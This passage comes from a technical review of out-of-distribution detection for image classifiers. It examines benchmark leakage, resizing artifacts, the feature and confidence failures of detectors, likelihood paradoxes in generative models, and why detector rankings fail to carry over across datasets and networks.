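If seven of a cat image's ten nearest neighbours are not cats, the image's leakage is 0.7. The index is the average leakage over all images. With ten equally common classes, neighbours picked at random would give an index of about 0.9.

| Dataset, compared by raw pixels | Index | Held-out classes with AUROC below 50% |
|---|---|---|
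| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.24 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 43% |
| Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) | 0.78 | 43% |

The last column is an average over three simple detectors. On CIFAR-10, the same score ranks some classes as anomalous and others as more normal than the ID images. Reversing the score would improve detection of the second group but worsen detection of the first, and a user doesn't know in advance which kind of anomaly will appear. Ascárate and colleagues therefore argue that such a test measures how the classes overlap and is weak evidence of a general ability to detect anomalies.

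The index is a rough guide. When the team compared Fashion-MNIST images using a network's compressed descriptions of them instead of their pixels, the index hardly changed (0.23), but the share of classes with an AUROC below 50% rose from 3% to 23%.

Balachandran tried the same index on the 52 cases from the leak trial. It separated leaked from clean cases no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 52%, while his own test scored 99.5%. The comparison is unfair because the index measures overlap, and the leaked classes formed clusters separate from the other classes and were wrongly included in the fit set. Balachandran accepts that the two methods find different faults and recommends using both.

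### Differences unrelated to the classes

The resized test images that Liang and colleagues made for CIFAR have the opposite effect and make detectors look better. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in them. To find out how much this mattered, they built a detector that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives a total variation (TV), and compares the total with the training average:

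smoothness score = | TV(x) − average TV of the training images |

A high score here means "unlike the training data". These are its AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset:

| OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7% |
| ImageNet, faulty resizing | 90.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.9% |
| LSUN, correct resizing | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, correct resizing | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

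The score is useless on the same kinds of scenes when the images are resized correctly, so an AUROC of 95% on the faulty images is not evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar content. Tack and colleagues also selected new images for the corrected sets, which may explain part of the drop but is unlikely to explain one this large on its own.

Removing the faulty sets does not solve the problem, because the smoothness score also does well on SVHN, which has no known resizing fault and is still part of OpenOOD.

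The Mahalanobis score, a more serious detector, also seems to have benefited from faulty test images. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) quotes a published AUROC of 98.2% for it with CIFAR-100 as ID and the resized LSUN as OOD. On the corrected LSUN images, its AUROC was only 51.8%. The second test used 40 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes as ID, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

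Under Zhang and Wischik's definition of OOD, a detector is right to reject an image because of noise from resizing. The benchmark result is therefore misleading only to readers who take it as evidence of how well the detector identifies new classes.

### Testing for new classes without a change of source

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD, a test set meant to differ from ImageNet only in its classes. They started with ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet's, and removed every ImageNet class along with all broader and narrower categories. They also removed all living things because the category tree handles them inconsistently, for instance by not placing "cattle" under "herbivore". They then spent 20 hours selecting 637 categories by hand and another six removing mislabelled images, which left about 31,800 images.

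They compared this dataset with OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 networks.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |

ASH goes from leading MSP by 5.5 points to trailing it by 0.3 points. None of the eight alternatives to MSP beats it by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD.

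The classes in the two datasets differ as well as the sources, so this comparison can't settle the cause. Three further experiments support the explanation that detectors respond to style or source:

- Yang and colleagues grouped images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet picture, as measured by a separate network. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps large feature values) were better at detecting known classes in unusual styles than new classes in ordinary photographs.
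- They zoomed in on an ostrich that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The network still gave the right answer with 98% confidence. But ViM had ranked the original above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images and ranked the zoomed version above only 61.6%. This is a single picture, so it illustrates the effect without showing how common it is.
- They ran detectors on five networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and so had no known classes. The detectors still gave blurred pictures lower scores than ordinary ImageNet photographs, while ImageNet-OOD came out close to 50%.

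The random networks also gave pictures with added noise *higher* scores than ordinary photographs. An incidental difference can therefore make a detector look worse as well as better, depending on which way it moves the score.

Researchers disagree about whether ImageNet-OOD has removed such differences. Yang and colleagues say its shared collection process minimizes them. Rozumnyi and colleagues object that both ImageNet-OOD and NINCO take their images from outside the 1,000-class dataset, which could leave a difference for detectors to exploit. Their Fi-ImageNet-1k avoids this problem, but it consists of unusually hard cases, so we cannot tell how much matching the source raises its error rates.

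## Why do detectors accept inputs from a different distribution?

Detectors also accept many OOD images from hand-checked test sets, such as NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, so faulty test data explain only part of the error. Users want to know whether an input came from the training distribution, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors measure something else. A feature-based detector, such as the Mahalanobis score, measures how far the input's features in the classifier are from those of the training data. A logit-based detector, such as MSP, measures how confident the classifier is in its choice among its own labels. These measurements often lead to the right answer, but Li and colleagues found many cases in which they don't.

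### Features that do not differ

A classifier learns features that distinguish its training classes, and nothing in its training pushes it to learn others. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, cats and trucks), then tested it on dogs. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a plane or a truck, and dogs have those too. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

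To estimate how much this matters in larger networks, the team built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested on held-out images. A real detector can't train on the OOD images it will be given, so the oracle's AUROC is a rough ceiling for detectors that use the same features. The team tested the oracle with four ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets, and on the harder datasets even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD images.

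Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from 100% "irreducible error". That term is too strong, because the oracle uses only a flat boundary and the features just before the output layer. A curved boundary, or features from an earlier layer, might separate some of the remaining images.

### Useful features among irrelevant ones

Even if some of an OOD image's features are unusual, they may have little effect on a score that combines hundreds of features. Suppose the features of ID images follow independent normal distributions, and an OOD image's few unusual features add 30 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. With 32 features, the squared distances of ID images have a standard deviation of 8, so an extra 30 is almost four standard deviations. With 512 features, the standard deviation is 32, so the same increase is less than one standard deviation and is hard to distinguish from the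 variation among ID images.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by computing the Mahalanobis score from only the most useful directions. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

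A user could not copy this procedure, because finding the directions and deciding how many to keep both require OOD data. The 32 directions that helped one Vision Transformer on ImageNet-OOD also made its detection considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only ID data, but with the Vision Transformers they did little or no better on ImageNet-OOD than the plain Mahalanobis score.

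### Marks in unfamiliar colours

The weighting of directions may also explain why black ink on a skin picture is harder to detect than red ink, as Anthony and colleagues found. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = Σ d_k² / λ_k

where d_k is the input's deviation along direction k and λ_k is the variance of the training features in that direction. A deviation of 3 adds 36 to D² if the variance is 0.25, but only 1 if the variance is 9. Anthony and colleagues propose that changes of colour move an image's features mostly along high-variance directions, where the score hardly counts them.

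They first showed that the effect depends on which features the classifier has learned to use. They trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on a chest X-ray, and then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, with AUROC falling by an average of 6.3% from the brightest to the darkest. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, and AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest to the brightest. The squares were the same in both tests, so their brightness alone can't explain the reversal.

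The full study covered 40 detectors and seven benchmarks, made from skin pictures, chest X-rays and photographs of pills and metal nuts. On the skin pictures, marks unlike the lesion lowered the AUROC of feature-based detectors by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 1.5 points for detectors based on the classifier's confidence. These are some of the false-acceptance rates for ink, at a threshold that accepts 80% of ID pictures:

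| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 24.1% | 56.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 54.2% | 63.6% |
| MSP | 52.0% | 52.3% |

Only 22 pictures had red ink alone. The team repeated the test with 25 trained networks, but this doesn't make up for the small number of pictures. The colour charts were a larger sample, with 947 in colours close to the lesion's and 1,186 in others. The Mahalanobis AUROC for the charts was 96.7% for similar colours and 95.4% for the rest. The team picked each detector's best settings separately for each type of mark. With features from some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size for ink is uncertain.

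To test their explanation, Anthony and colleagues measured how well each direction in feature space separated similar from dissimilar colours. High-variance directions tended to do this better (a rank correlation of 0.47). They then used the colour charts to find the five most colour-sensitive directions, deleted them and tested the detectors on ink. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 63.6% to 75.8% for ink of dissimilar colours and stayed at about 77% for red ink.

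Deleting directions is only a partial remedy. Deleting ten instead of five lowered the AUROC to 59.4% for dissimilar colours and 53.7% for red. One detector, XOOD-M, did worse on both groups even with five deleted. Finding the directions also requires pictures with marks of several colours, though here directions found with one kind of mark did help with another. Training on randomly recoloured pictures, which requires no such examples, had inconsistent effects, and the stronger version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

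Deleting the colour directions improves detection, but the score's low weighting of colour changes doesn't fully explain why. If that were the only problem, deletion should make detection harder, because colour changes would then have no weight at all. The improvement suggests that these directions were also making dissimilar marks look typical, or adding variation that hid other differences.

### Uncertainty about the label

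Logit-based detectors use the same features, so they also fail when those features don't differ between in-distribution and OOD inputs. Even when the features do differ, these detectors can fail because uncertainty about the label is not the same as uncertainty about where an input came from. The softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for "something else", so an OOD image that resembles one class much more than the others gets a confident label.

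Li and colleagues trained a small network only on cars and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate dogs from trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet made a similar mistake with images of stripes from the Textures dataset, where several logit-based scores did little better than guessing.

Classifiers can also be unsure about in-distribution inputs. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier can reasonably be unsure which one to name. Logit-based scores had AUROCs of only about 60% when distinguishing such pictures from ImageNet-OOD. A threshold low enough to accept most of these pictures also accepts many out-of-distribution ones.

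Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images when it accepted 95% of ID images. That average depends partly on the choice of images. For MSP with a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues report almost the same rate as Lee and Kang on Textures (66.2% and 66.3%) but a very different rate on iNaturalist (70.3% and 52.9%), probably because the two teams used different iNaturalist images.

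Li and colleagues also tested detectors on text, using BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Logit-based detectors accepted 95–96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. Random guessing would give the same rate. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data. If BART labels the pairs correctly, accepting them is an error only if the detector is meant to reject all data from a new source.

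### Attempts to repair classifier-based detectors

Outlier exposure tries to make uncertainty a better guide by training the classifier to be unsure about foreign images. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = (error on ID images) + α × (error on outlier images, where the target is equal probability for every class)

Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and outliers from a collection related to TinyImageNet. It improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other sources or had been corrupted. A classifier trained to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures can also become unsure about unusual pictures of classes it knows, such as trucks.

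Another approach is to add a class for "anything else". One network learned to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure a different kind of uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, and their disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs remain just as different from the training data. They fitted a Bayesian output layer to a network's features for planes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary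 network.

That experiment is weaker evidence against ensembles of whole networks. A single output layer has few ways to fit a large dataset, but whole networks that make the same predictions on every training image can still make different predictions on images from another distribution. No amount of ID data determines what a flexible network does outside the ID region.

Larger networks help, but the error remains considerable. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 77.4% of the images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale unlabelled images. Even the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect with ViT-G/14, and the best real detector did worse than the oracle. As with SSB-hard, some of the gains may come from pretraining on the test categories, since Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

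### High likelihoods from generative models

A detector that rejects images with a low density under a generative model can fail badly, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* A generative model seems better suited to the task than a classifier because it learns the distribution of the training images, and many such models can calculate the density p(x) of any image x. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model that calculates exact densities, and measured the average number of bits it needed per pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

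| Training data | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejected low-density images would therefore accept nearly all the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model had the same fault, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

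Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the house numbers in SVHN have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much like the narrow spike inside a wider bell curve described earlier. Reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per value.

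A general formula shows why simple images have an advantage. If a model has density p and the test images come from a distribution q, their average log-likelihood is

average of log p(x) = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the test images, which is low if they are simple and alike, and KL(q‖p) measures how badly the model fits them. A model trained on CIFAR-10 fits images of house numbers worse than it fits CIFAR-10 images, but the entropy of the house numbers can be low enough to outweigh the poor fit.

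Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, give another reason why these models fit out-of-distribution images better than one might expect. Normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow, learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and much of what they learn applies to any natural image. A model can therefore predict the pixels of a house number quite well without having learned anything about house numbers.

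### Is the model wrong, or the use of density?

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attributed these errors to judging inputs by their density. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. An image at the centre would have an extremely high likelihood but be nothing like a typical sample. They therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This method detected the out-of-distribution images in several cases where detection had previously failed.

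Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argued in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the high likelihoods are estimation errors by the model. The 2019 explanation assumes that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, but nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, even in an infinite sample. If the true density of house numbers is zero, KL(q‖p) is infinite for a perfect model, and a detector based on that model would reject every house number. They also showed that a model can make such errors even when it generates realistic samples and has a good likelihood on held-out ID data.

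*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) disputes this diagnosis. It reports that likelihoods also fail to distinguish OOD images from images the model itself generates, and poor fit to the training data would not explain this failure. It proposes that the failure occurs because simple images occupy thin, low-dimensional regions, where the density can be high while the total probability is close to zero.

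These two accounts are compatible. A perfect model would give house numbers no density, so the model is wrong. But a thin region of high density contains almost no probability, so it hardly affects the likelihood of the training images, and training does little to remove it.

Better models have not reliably solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The flows that assigned higher likelihood to portraits were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator, trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed on Textures, where it could often reconstruct noisy pictures of patterns it had never trained on.

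A simple example from the same paper shows why a more accurate model can be a worse detector. The ID data have mean 0, the OOD data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The density of an accurate model, centred on 0, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the ID data very poorly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%. This is because its density then decreases from low values to high ones, as does the ratio of ID to OOD likelihood.

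### Later attempts with generative models

Several later methods correct the likelihood. Some subtract an estimate of the image's complexity, such as its compressed file size. Others take the ratio of two models' likelihoods, which requires a suitable second model. Zhang and Wischik consider these ratios a principled solution rather than a patch, and think they differ mainly in how they construct the second distribution.

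*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a flow but ignores the likelihood. The flow turns an image into 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the image is ID. The method then works in three steps:

1. It tests whether the numbers follow a normal distribution.
2. It tests whether they are correlated, by looking for dominant frequencies.
3. It compares both results with those for ID images and uses the more unusual one as the score.

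In tests between CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, the method outperformed the plain likelihood, the typicality test and a detector that combines several statistics. Its threshold controls false rejection, but an inaccurate flow can still increase false acceptance. The three datasets differ in much more than their classes, so the results don't show that the method can detect a new kind of animal among photographs of animals.

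Resizing can still distort such tests. The same paper describes an earlier detector based on diffusion models whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 99.9% when its developers enlarged the smaller images but 50.2% when they shrank the larger ones.

### Is the whole approach misconceived?

Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers trained only on ID data to detect OOD data is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Their experiments support a weaker claim, that such detectors fail in predictable ways and aren't guaranteed to work. A detector's score can be useful even if it doesn't directly measure whether an input is OOD. For example, the best detector for EVA02-L accepts only 1.2% of iNaturalist plants, although nobody designed that network to recognise OOD images.

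Whether a detector is wrong to measure uncertainty about the label also depends on what the detector is for. *GradPCA* (2025), much like Averly and Chao, defines the practical goal as finding inputs that a model can't label reliably. Uncertainty about the label is relevant to that goal, but it doesn't help detect the dogs that a network confidently labels as trucks, and accepting those is an error under either definition.

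The claim that features don't differ is convincing for a network trained on three classes but much less so for broadly trained models. SigLIP2-g, for example, separated most of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images from the known classes once it had the correct names for those images. This doesn't refute Li and colleagues' narrower argument, which is about classifiers trained only on ID data. It does support their second point, that the useful information is often present but a detector can't pick it out without knowing what the foreign inputs are.

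Li and colleagues recommend that detectors estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the likelihood ratio and on the share of inputs that are OOD, so calculating it requires p_out, which is unknown, as well as p_in. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no score based on p_in alone can avoid this problem. For example, every face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6, so a score based on those probabilities is the same for every throw and can't tell a fair die from one that always lands on six. More generally, some other distributions produce exactly the same scores as the ID data, so a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of inputs from those distributions.

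*GradPCA* gives a similar theorem for any fixed detector, including one that uses a classifier, a generative model or a list of names. This limit applies to Li and colleagues' proposal as much as to the methods they criticise. Every detector depends on some assumption about what out-of-distribution inputs look like, and its false-acceptance rate is low only for inputs that fit that assumption. Outlier images and negative labels at least make the assumption explicit, so a user can compare it with the inputs they expect.

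## Does a low error rate on one benchmark carry over to other data?

A low error rate on one benchmark often does not carry over to other data, because the false-acceptance rate depends on the OOD images, the ID images and the network that supplies the features. Using a detector chosen from an ImageNet ranking on satellite images changes at least one of these, and the ranking can reverse.

### Seven detectors on seventeen datasets

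De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets, including bird species, satellite pictures and line drawings, all with the same CLIP network. With CLIP, the logits are the similarities between an image and the class names, and MaxLogit is the largest of them. MCM (maximum concept matching) is the largest softmax probability computed from these similarities. GL-MCM adds a similar comparison for parts of the image. MSP is the same as MCM except that it first multiplies the similarities by CLIP's own scaling factor, which increases the differences between them.

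ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST kept their usual OOD sets, and the other datasets shared the OOD images normally paired with ImageNet. These are some of the false-acceptance rates at 95% ID acceptance:

| Detector | ImageNet | CUB-200 (birds) | EuroSAT (satellite) | CIFAR-100 | MNIST (digits) | Mean of 16 datasets | Highest of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68% | 77% | 98% | 87% | 35% | 64% | 98% |
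| MaxLogit | 75% | 2% | 61% | 65% | 24% | 51% | 100% |
| Energy | 97% | 21% | 22% | 78% | 33% | 68% | 100% |
| MCM | 61% | 23% | 98% | 83% | 32% | 56% | 98% |
| GL-MCM | 51% | 47% | 88% | 68% | 32% | 52% | 96% |
| Mahalanobis | 96% | 2% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 35% | 96% |
| NegLabel | 47% | 2% | 38% | 89% | 70% | 37% | 89% |

(The last two columns omit a texture dataset because some of its OOD images came from the same source.)

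Every detector accepts more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset. The Mahalanobis score has the lowest mean error rate, and it accepts almost no OOD images when satellite images are the ID data. On ImageNet, however, it accepts 96%, slightly more than the 95% that random guessing would accept. Someone who chose a detector for satellite images by its ImageNet ranking would therefore pass over the best one in the table.

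Contamination probably inflates some of the highest rates. Five of the datasets are drawings and paintings from the DomainNet collection, and the team did not remove OOD photographs that show the same kinds of object. All of MaxLogit's rates above 80% come from this collection. Without it, MaxLogit's highest rate would be about 75%, but the other six detectors would still exceed 80% in at least one case.

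The best detector can also depend on the network. De la Jara and colleagues repeated the test with two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using the five detectors that need only the class names and the image. They averaged the DomainNet styles into one result, giving 13 results per model. The best detector depended on the model in seven of the 13. With textures as the ID data, for example, MaxLogit was best with PE-Core, accepting 35.0% of OOD images. With SigLIP2 it accepted 71.5%, and GL-MCM was best at 54.0%.

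### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain most of these reversals with two quantities computed from an image's logits ℓ:

level = max ℓ

sharpness = max ℓ − mean ℓ

Level is how strongly the image matches its best class, and sharpness is how far that class stands out from the rest. Since a softmax score depends only on the differences between logits, it responds to sharpness but not to level. Here are two images with made-up logits for three classes, where the second image's logits are the first's plus 3:

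| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 2 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 67% | 5 | 1 |

Adding 3 to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by e³ and their total by e³ too, so the probabilities stay the same. For MCM the link with sharpness is even closer. CLIP's similarities differ so little from each other that, with K classes and a softmax temperature of T,

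MCM ≈ 1/K + sharpness / (K·T)

Replacing MCM with sharpness itself changed the measured rates on the main benchmarks by less than 0.2 percentage points.

On the bird dataset CUB-200, MCM accepts 23% of OOD images, while MaxLogit, which scores an image by how strongly it matches its best class name, accepts 2%. A likely reason is that all 200 class names are birds. A photograph of a sparrow matches many of them fairly well, so no single name stands out, but it matches them all much better than a photograph of a chair does. ImageNet's 1,000 class names are far more varied, so an ID image tends to match one name distinctly. MCM does better there, accepting 61% of OOD images compared with 75% for MaxLogit.

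MCM does even worse on satellite pictures because none of their class names clearly matches them. In a larger run with EuroSAT as the ID data, MCM's AUROC was 20%, which means it usually scored the OOD image higher than the satellite picture.

The energy score, as this study computes it, has the opposite weakness. It mostly reflects the average similarity, so it barely changes when one match is clearly the best. Similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give an energy of 1.302, and three similarities of 0.20 give 1.299. If the similarities were first multiplied by 100, the largest would dominate, and the energy score would rank images almost as MaxLogit does. The 97% on ImageNet therefore applies to one version of the energy score, and other versions could do much better.

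NegLabel fails for a different reason. It takes its negative labels from a dictionary, and it picked nearly the same words whatever the ID data were (at least 89.5% overlap with the ImageNet list). Compared with MCM, those words lowered the false-acceptance rate by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on MNIST.

When the ID data are paintings or infographics, neither level nor sharpness separates the two groups well, and the problem is in the features themselves.

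### A combined score

De la Jara and colleagues propose a wrapper for existing detectors, the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG). It works in three steps:

1. It computes the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness of an image. (Its versions of level and sharpness also use parts of the image.)
2. It converts each of these into a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID images.
3. It takes the lowest of the three percentiles as the new score.

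Suppose an image is at the 60th percentile for MCM and the 70th for sharpness but only the 1st for level. Its new score is 1%, so a detector that rejects the lowest 5% of ID images will almost certainly reject it. If the score were the average of the three percentiles, it would be about 44%, and the detector would accept the image.

On ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST, weighted equally, the guard lowered MCM's false-acceptance rate from 42.6% to 30.5% and GL-MCM's from 38.1% to 28.8%. It also made the choice of original detector matter much less, narrowing the gap between the best and worst of five detectors that use no outside word list from 29.9 points to 3.3. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised MCM's rate to 54.1%, so the gain doesn't come merely from taking a minimum.

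However, the team developed the guard on the same five datasets that produced these figures. In a wider test with three detectors, nine networks and those five datasets, it made 55 of the 135 combinations worse, one by 16 points. A milder version limited the worst increase to one point, but its average improvement was only 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full version. The team also chose the milder version's strength after seeing where the original had failed. On DomainNet with CLIP, the guarded detectors still accepted about 80–85% of OOD images. The guard reduces the harm from a bad choice of detector, but a user still has to test it.

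### From photographs to tissue

Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, report an even larger reversal. They tested nine detectors on photographs, with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data, and on microscope images of bowel tissue. These are AUROCs for three of the detectors, with iNaturalist as the OOD set for the photographs:

| Network | MCM: photos | MCM: tissue | Energy: photos | Energy: tissue | Mahalanobis: photos | Mahalanobis: tissue |
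|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.7% | 31.2% | 98.5% | 43.6% | 93.1% | 79.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.3% | 52.1% | 98.9% | 60.4% | 94.6% | 86.3% |
| SigLIP | 98.9% | 63.3% | 99.3% | 60.9% | 95.8% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 99.1% | 59.0% | 99.3% | 69.5% | 95.4% | 81.2% |

With the first network, MCM and the energy score fall below 50%, so they usually rate the foreign tissue as more normal than the familiar tissue. With the other three networks, both detectors are above chance on this dataset, though far below their results on photographs. Wisell and Sekeh's own figures therefore don't support their claim that such detectors invert on every general-purpose network.

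The photograph and tissue tests are also hard to compare. In the photograph test, the OOD images come from entirely different datasets than the ID images, while in the tissue test both come from the same collection, with five tissue types as ID and three others (debris, lymphocytes and mucus) as OOD. Separating classes within one collection would probably be harder even if both tests used photographs, so the move to medicine probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Each test also has only 250 ID and 250 OOD images, and Wisell and Sekeh report no false-acceptance rates.

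*OpenMIBOOD* is stronger evidence that detector rankings on photographs don't carry over to medical images, because it covers 24 detectors and 14 datasets of cells, keyhole surgery and scans. On its near-OOD sets, the energy score had an average AUROC of 48.8%, and ViM had 80.7%. In general, detectors that use features did better on the medical images, while those that use logits or probabilities did better on ImageNet.

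One of its classifiers, trained on surgical instruments, had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled familiar pictures "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to pictures of robotic instruments it had never seen. Any confidence threshold that accepted most real graspers would also have accepted most of these mislabelled pictures.

The best detector in OpenMIBOOD, a version of the Mahalanobis score that uses several layers of the network, averaged 96.1% on the near-OOD sets. But it learned how to weight the layers from examples of both ID and OOD data. It also did much worse when the scanner stayed the same and only the type of cell changed, so a hospital that expects new diseases on its existing scanner shouldn't rely on the average.

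### Other networks

Ordinary classifiers show the same pattern as vision-language models. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on two types of classifier trained on four small-image datasets. The first was VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and the second was a pretrained Vision Transformer, fine-tuned for the study.

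With VGG-13, the energy and maximum logit scores were usually among the best on OOD sets close to the training data. On more distant sets, the best scores compared an input's features with each class's average or measured its distance from the boundary between classes. With the Vision Transformer, the best scores mostly measured how poorly the main directions of the training features can reproduce a new input's features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link this to each class's features clustering much more tightly in VGG-13 than in the transformer.

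The main metric is the share of inputs that a detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds, rather than the false-acceptance rate. At a single 95% threshold, the best detector stayed in the leading group in 83% of 48 comparisons, so the choice of metric probably doesn't explain the pattern.

They also tried to predict good detectors for a new network from eight measurements of this clustering, using no OOD data from that network. After learning from VGG-13, the method produced a shortlist of about eight detectors for ResNet-18. On near-OOD data, the best detector on the shortlist was 0.93 points worse than the best of all 22, compared with 2.08 points for the strongest single detector. But the user still has to pick one detector from the shortlist. The best detector on a random shortlist of the same length was only 1.46 points worse than the best of all 22,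 so much of the apparent gain comes from counting only the best of about eight detectors. On ImageNet networks and Vision Transformers, the method did about as well as a random shortlist.

*MetaOOD* (2024) instead trains a model on how each detector did on earlier dataset pairs, then uses it to predict which will do best on a new pair. *M3OOD* (2025) applies the idea to inputs that combine several kinds of data, and states the underlying assumption that a detector which did well on similar datasets will do well again. But it is hard to know which datasets are similar in the way that matters. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a source, yet in the study by De la Jara and colleagues, NegLabel accepted 36% of OOD images on one and 89% on the other. The best detector also changed, from MaxLogit to Mahalanobis.

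### Blank images

Good results on difficult photographs don't even guarantee good results on blank images. Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images such as plain black, plain white or noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet. These are some of the acceptance rates for two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K:

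| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis score did well on NINCO's photographs but accepted every blank image as in-distribution. A covered lens or a broken camera could produce such images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis were among the better detectors on NINCO, but each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

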